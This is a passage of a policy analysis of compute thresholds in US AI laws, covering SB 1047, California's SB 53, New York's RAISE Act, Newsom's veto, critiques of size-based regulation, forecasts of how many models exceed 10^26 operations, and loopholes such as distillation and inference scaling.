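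The committee's staff doubted that 3 × 10^25 operations was a sensible threshold for fine-tuning. Below it, the original developer remained responsible for what other people made from the model, even if they added almost a third as much training as it had started with. Far less fine-tuning than that can change how a model behaves. The staff cited OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begin to have an effect. They compared this with a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training, which is 65 million times as many. Counting operations works poorly for fine-tuning, because a small amount could remove a model's safeguards.

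The August change also seems to have left a gap. The final bill extended many of the original developer's duties to "covered model derivatives", but its definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting error, since the section-by-section summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

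### The second condition in later state laws

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California and New York both passed laws that kept the 10^26 threshold but ended up with a different second condition. California's SB 53 was signed on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, regardless of cost. All developers of such models must publish basic information about them and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, including publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar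 year.

An earlier draft set the revenue figure at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added it to avoid overburdening smaller startups, which was also Wiener's stated aim for the cost criterion. Revenue does not depend on the price of chips, so cheaper computing no longer exempts anyone. Instead, it brings more companies under the lighter duties, because more of them can afford 10^26 operations. But under a revenue test, a new company with billions of dollars from investors and few sales could train one of the largest models and still avoid the heavier duties.

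The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used a test similar to SB 1047's. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It counted only the cost of the "final training run", which excluded failed runs, whereas SB 1047 had left unclear whether they counted. At Clark's prices, the relevant cost of 10^26 operations would be $69 million, not $104 million.

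The act also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, which buys only 7.2 × 10^24 operations at Clark's prices. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so a company whose only frontier model was a $6 million distillation would have had no duties.

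Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended act on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) drops both the cost criterion and the distillation rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the new revenue threshold for large developers matches the one in SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

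| Law | Compute threshold | Second condition | Post-training | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Separate rule for fine-tuning a covered model | Agency could change compute figures from 2027 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | Counts toward 10^26 | Annual recommendations to the Legislature from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, first version | 10^26, except for distilled models | Compute cost above $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | Not specified | No procedure |
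| RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | Counts toward 10^26 | Annual report with any recommended changes from 2028 |

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the same wording to include in the total both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 1047 left this unclear for a developer's own models, because it defined fine-tuning only as further training of a model that was already covered. Under the newer laws, a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a frontier model. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not seem to become a frontier developer, because the definition refers to computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

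The newer laws give officials less power over the threshold than SB 1047 would have. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the Legislature change it, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of operations lets developers tell in advance whether they will be covered, but outsiders can't easily verify it when developers keep their figures private.

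## Newsom's veto and the dispute over regulating by size

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, a month after the Legislature passed it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted developers to adopt safety protocols. But he objected to how the bill chose which models to cover.

Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not mention 10^26 or propose another number, and his first two objections apply to any threshold based on size.

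### Whether smaller models can be as dangerous

Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model. The most detailed case against compute thresholds had come out two months earlier, in Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of compute. They clean their training data, train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and fine-tune models to follow instructions. On a public leaderboard, the best models with no more than 13 billion parameters went from an average score of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180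 billion.

Comparing models by parameter count makes this case look stronger than it is, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that training the smallest Llama-3 model took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as many as GPT-3. GPT-3 has about 22 times as many parameters, but Llama-3 took more compute because Meta trained it on roughly fifty times as much text.

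Hooker's point about gains after pre-training is harder to answer. She cites an estimate that techniques such as letting a model reason step by step, or generating several answers and keeping the best, improve performance by a factor of 5 to 20. Heim and Koessler accept a similar range for post-training enhancements, expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26. Developers of larger models can use the same techniques, so the largest models may well stay ahead, but a fixed number of operations still corresponds to greater ability each year.

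Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as only the first of two stages. Compute determines which models regulators examine, and capability tests then determine which precautions each model needs. They complained that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about this role. They also expect efficiency gains to arrive gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for the same two stages. SB 1047 partly followed this design, since a model's size and cost determined whether the developer had to assess it, and the assessment determined whether the developer could release it. However, developers had to build a shutdown capability for every covered model, whatever the tests showed.

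A first filter still has to catch the dangerous models, because any it misses never reach the second stage. In the AP report that KSL reprinted, Wiener answered that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities. That was a good reason to leave out the models of 2024, but it doesn't apply to a model trained two years later with 5 × 10^25 operations and better methods.

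Mowshowitz, the blogger who had criticized the addition of the cost criterion, did not believe that Newsom meant the objection. He noted that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier that the bill might have a "chilling effect", and argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered small models. Mowshowitz seems right about the politics, but small models could be dangerous even if Newsom had other reasons for the veto.

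Later models have strengthened the objection. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had shifted effort to post-training for step-by-step reasoning. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or under about 6.3 × 10^25 operations.

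GPT-5 was probably below the 10^26 threshold, but outsiders can't be sure. Epoch gives no total for GPT-5, but its low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which would put GPT-5 under the threshold too. However, Epoch's article on GPT-5 uses an illustrative figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, which would buy almost 3 × 10^26 operations at Clark's 2024 prices.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training, and in many cases "considerably less". A reply notes that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so Mythos and Fable could have used more.

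So Newsom was right that a model below the threshold could be among the most capable available. But the examples are general-purpose models from two of the largest developers, whereas he had warned about smaller, specialized ones. And Mythos, the model that most alarmed federal officials in 2026, may have been above the threshold.

Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That fall is partly due to cheaper chips and more efficient software for running models, so it doesn't show that the compute needed to train such a model fell by the same amount.

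### Regulating models or their uses

Newsom complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The bill would have heavily regulated a covered model behind a customer-service chatbot, but not a small model that helped run an electrical grid. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, similarly told the AP that widely used products could do more harm than larger experimental models and should meet a higher standard.

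Hooker adds a technical reason to look beyond individual models. Developers often connect several models, or give one model access to a search engine and other software. The combined system can do things that none of its parts can do alone, and a count of one model's training operations does not measure this. The count also does not distinguish a model that has had safety training from one that has not.

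The reply is that some dangers exist before anyone chooses a use. A thief can steal a model's weights during training and use them for any purpose. A developer that publishes the weights can't stop strangers from using them for an attack. Mowshowitz argued that a sufficiently general model can quickly be turned to almost any function, so a rule about functions comes too late and is hard to enforce. He also disputed Newsom's description of the bill, which restricted the release of unsafe models and left customers free to choose how to use safe ones.

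Use-based rules can also burden more people. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed to a California requirement that companies seeking state contracts document all their uses of generative AI. Such a rule applies even to companies that have never trained a model, whereas SB 1047's developer duties would have applied to perhaps a handful of companies.

For the catastrophic harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, the reply seems stronger than the objection. Federal officials now take much the same view, since Order 14409 classifies models by their hacking ability before wide release. Newsom's approach makes more sense for biased hiring software or a faulty medical tool, because the harm depends on where someone uses the model. A law can combine the two approaches, as the EU's AI Act does by regulating high-risk uses and setting a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler say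 that most requirements in a full regulatory system should not depend on training compute.

### The missing trajectory analysis

Newsom did not explain what an "empirical trajectory analysis" would contain. The phrase suggests evidence about how quickly AI capabilities are developing and when they become dangerous. Hooker had made a more precise version of the complaint, writing that none of the policies that used 10^25 or 10^26 justified the number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than they predict whether it can help someone build a weapon.

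This criticism of the number was fair, though no analysis available in 2024 could have identified the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. SB 1047's annual updates to the compute thresholds would have partly addressed the problem, but they could not have changed the dollar figure.

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Tino Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley would help lead the state's work on safeguards. Their group published its final document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. The group described training compute as the most attractive threshold among those based on a model's development costs, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. It was skeptical of generic thresholds based on developer size, and it advised lawmakers to plan for changing the metric as well as the number.

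Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) confirms that the threshold remains in force in California. His signature shows that he did not consider a training-compute threshold unacceptable in itself. SB 53 does nothing about small models, and its duties do not depend on how people use large ones, so his first two objections to SB 1047 apply to it almost unchanged.

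The most plausible reading is that Newsom cared more about the weight of the duties than about how the bill selected models. SB 53 requires developers to publish information, follow their own safety plans and report incidents, while SB 1047 could have barred a release and required annual outside audits. A crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, so his objections to SB 1047 were not necessarily a pretext. He may also have felt that the expert report supplied the evidence he had asked for, although SB 53's revenue test is the kind of developer-size threshold that the experts had doubts about.

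### How many models exceed the threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as large training runs become common. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted two public models above 10^26 operations in April 2025 and about 30 above 10^25. To forecast later counts, they projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share developers would use to train models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI made a separate forecast a month later, based on investment, chip prices and the length of training runs.

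| Forecast | Models counted | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Kumar and Manning | Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | Above 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

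Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch's run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models, which omits some obscure ones. Epoch also counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one model, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more models than Epoch counts.

Even the 2025 counts were uncertain. Epoch's mid-2025 list has only two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the second figure speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, so it can't have been one of the two models Kumar and Manning counted in April. Epoch had presumably lowered its estimate for another model in the meantime.

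By late 2026 the largest runs had become harder to track. In September, Epoch's summary of key figures still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's growth rate of five times a year would imply a run of around 2.5 × 10^27 a year after Grok 4. Either developers stopped scaling at that pace or they stopped publishing enough for outsiders to notice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) partly supports the second explanation, finding that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Epoch's forecast of 30 models by January 2027 may be about right, but public information is too limited to check it.

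### Ways around a fixed count

A developer can obtain a strong model without putting all the necessary compute into one training run. If a developer distills a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations into one that takes 10^25, the smaller model is at a tenth of the American threshold when only its own training run is counted, although it benefited from both runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the main threats to fixed thresholds, along with fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of pre-training compute.

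*Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune a smaller trained model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand a trained model by adding parameters and training it further. In each case, some of the compute was used in an earlier run, possibly by another company. The fourth technique is to use unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers.

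That last technique would add very little to a count of operations. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 8 × 10^15 operations for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Generating a thousand such answers and choosing the best takes 8 × 10^18, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could match one above it in this way. It also notes that a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it well.

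Specialized thresholds create loopholes. Hooker observed that a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. That threshold may also have been too low, because one protein model had already exceeded it by a factor of six without a clear increase in risk.

The simplest fix is to count more of the compute, as SB 53 and the EU's recitals do. Post-training once used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, but Epoch cites an estimate that it was growing tenfold every four months in 2025. At that rate, post-training would match pre-training within eight months if pre-training stayed the same size, so Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training is outdated. Counting the compute used to answer queries is much harder, because it depends on what customers do after release. *Inference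 Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests instead keeping 10^26 for pre-training and adding a second, smaller threshold for some systems.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds. These could be easier to administer, since Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the largest run grows fivefold, so does this threshold, and a new model as dangerous as one covered last year may not be covered. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest run, which is often secret.

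A lower threshold would cover more of the efficient models. A draft federal bill that circulated in October 2026 sets it at 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, says that Anthropic wrote the bill and that it would eventually cover much smaller startups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argues leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

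Sacks has a point about cost, because 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million at Clark's 2024 prices. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10^26 operations, the current state thresholds exclude some of the best models on the market. Heim and Koessler anticipated this conflict, noting that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold and that the growing number of small companies above it is a reason to raise it.

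### A trigger and a cap

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, supported SB 1047 and told the AP that the operation count was by general consensus the best measure available. He has also proposed much stricter limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements and lists his as prohibiting training above 10^27 operations, with licensing or monitoring from 10^25. His proposal would also prohibit computing above 10^20 operations per second, whereas Biden's order only required owners to report clusters of that speed. A cluster running at that speed would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 operations.

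Aguirre's cap is only twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and if Sacks is right about the leading models, developers have already reached it. Errors in the measure matter more under a cap than under a reporting threshold. If a reporting threshold covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and can still release it. A cap would stop the developer from training the model, so nobody could test whether it was harmless. Ben Horowitz, the venture capitalist who opposed SB 1047, asked what would happen if 10^26 operations was the size of model needed to "cure cancer". SB 1047 would have allowed a developer to train that model if it met the safety duties. Aguirre's proposal would require the developer to accept licensing or monitoring, and would make the training illegal if the cure took more than 10^27 operations.
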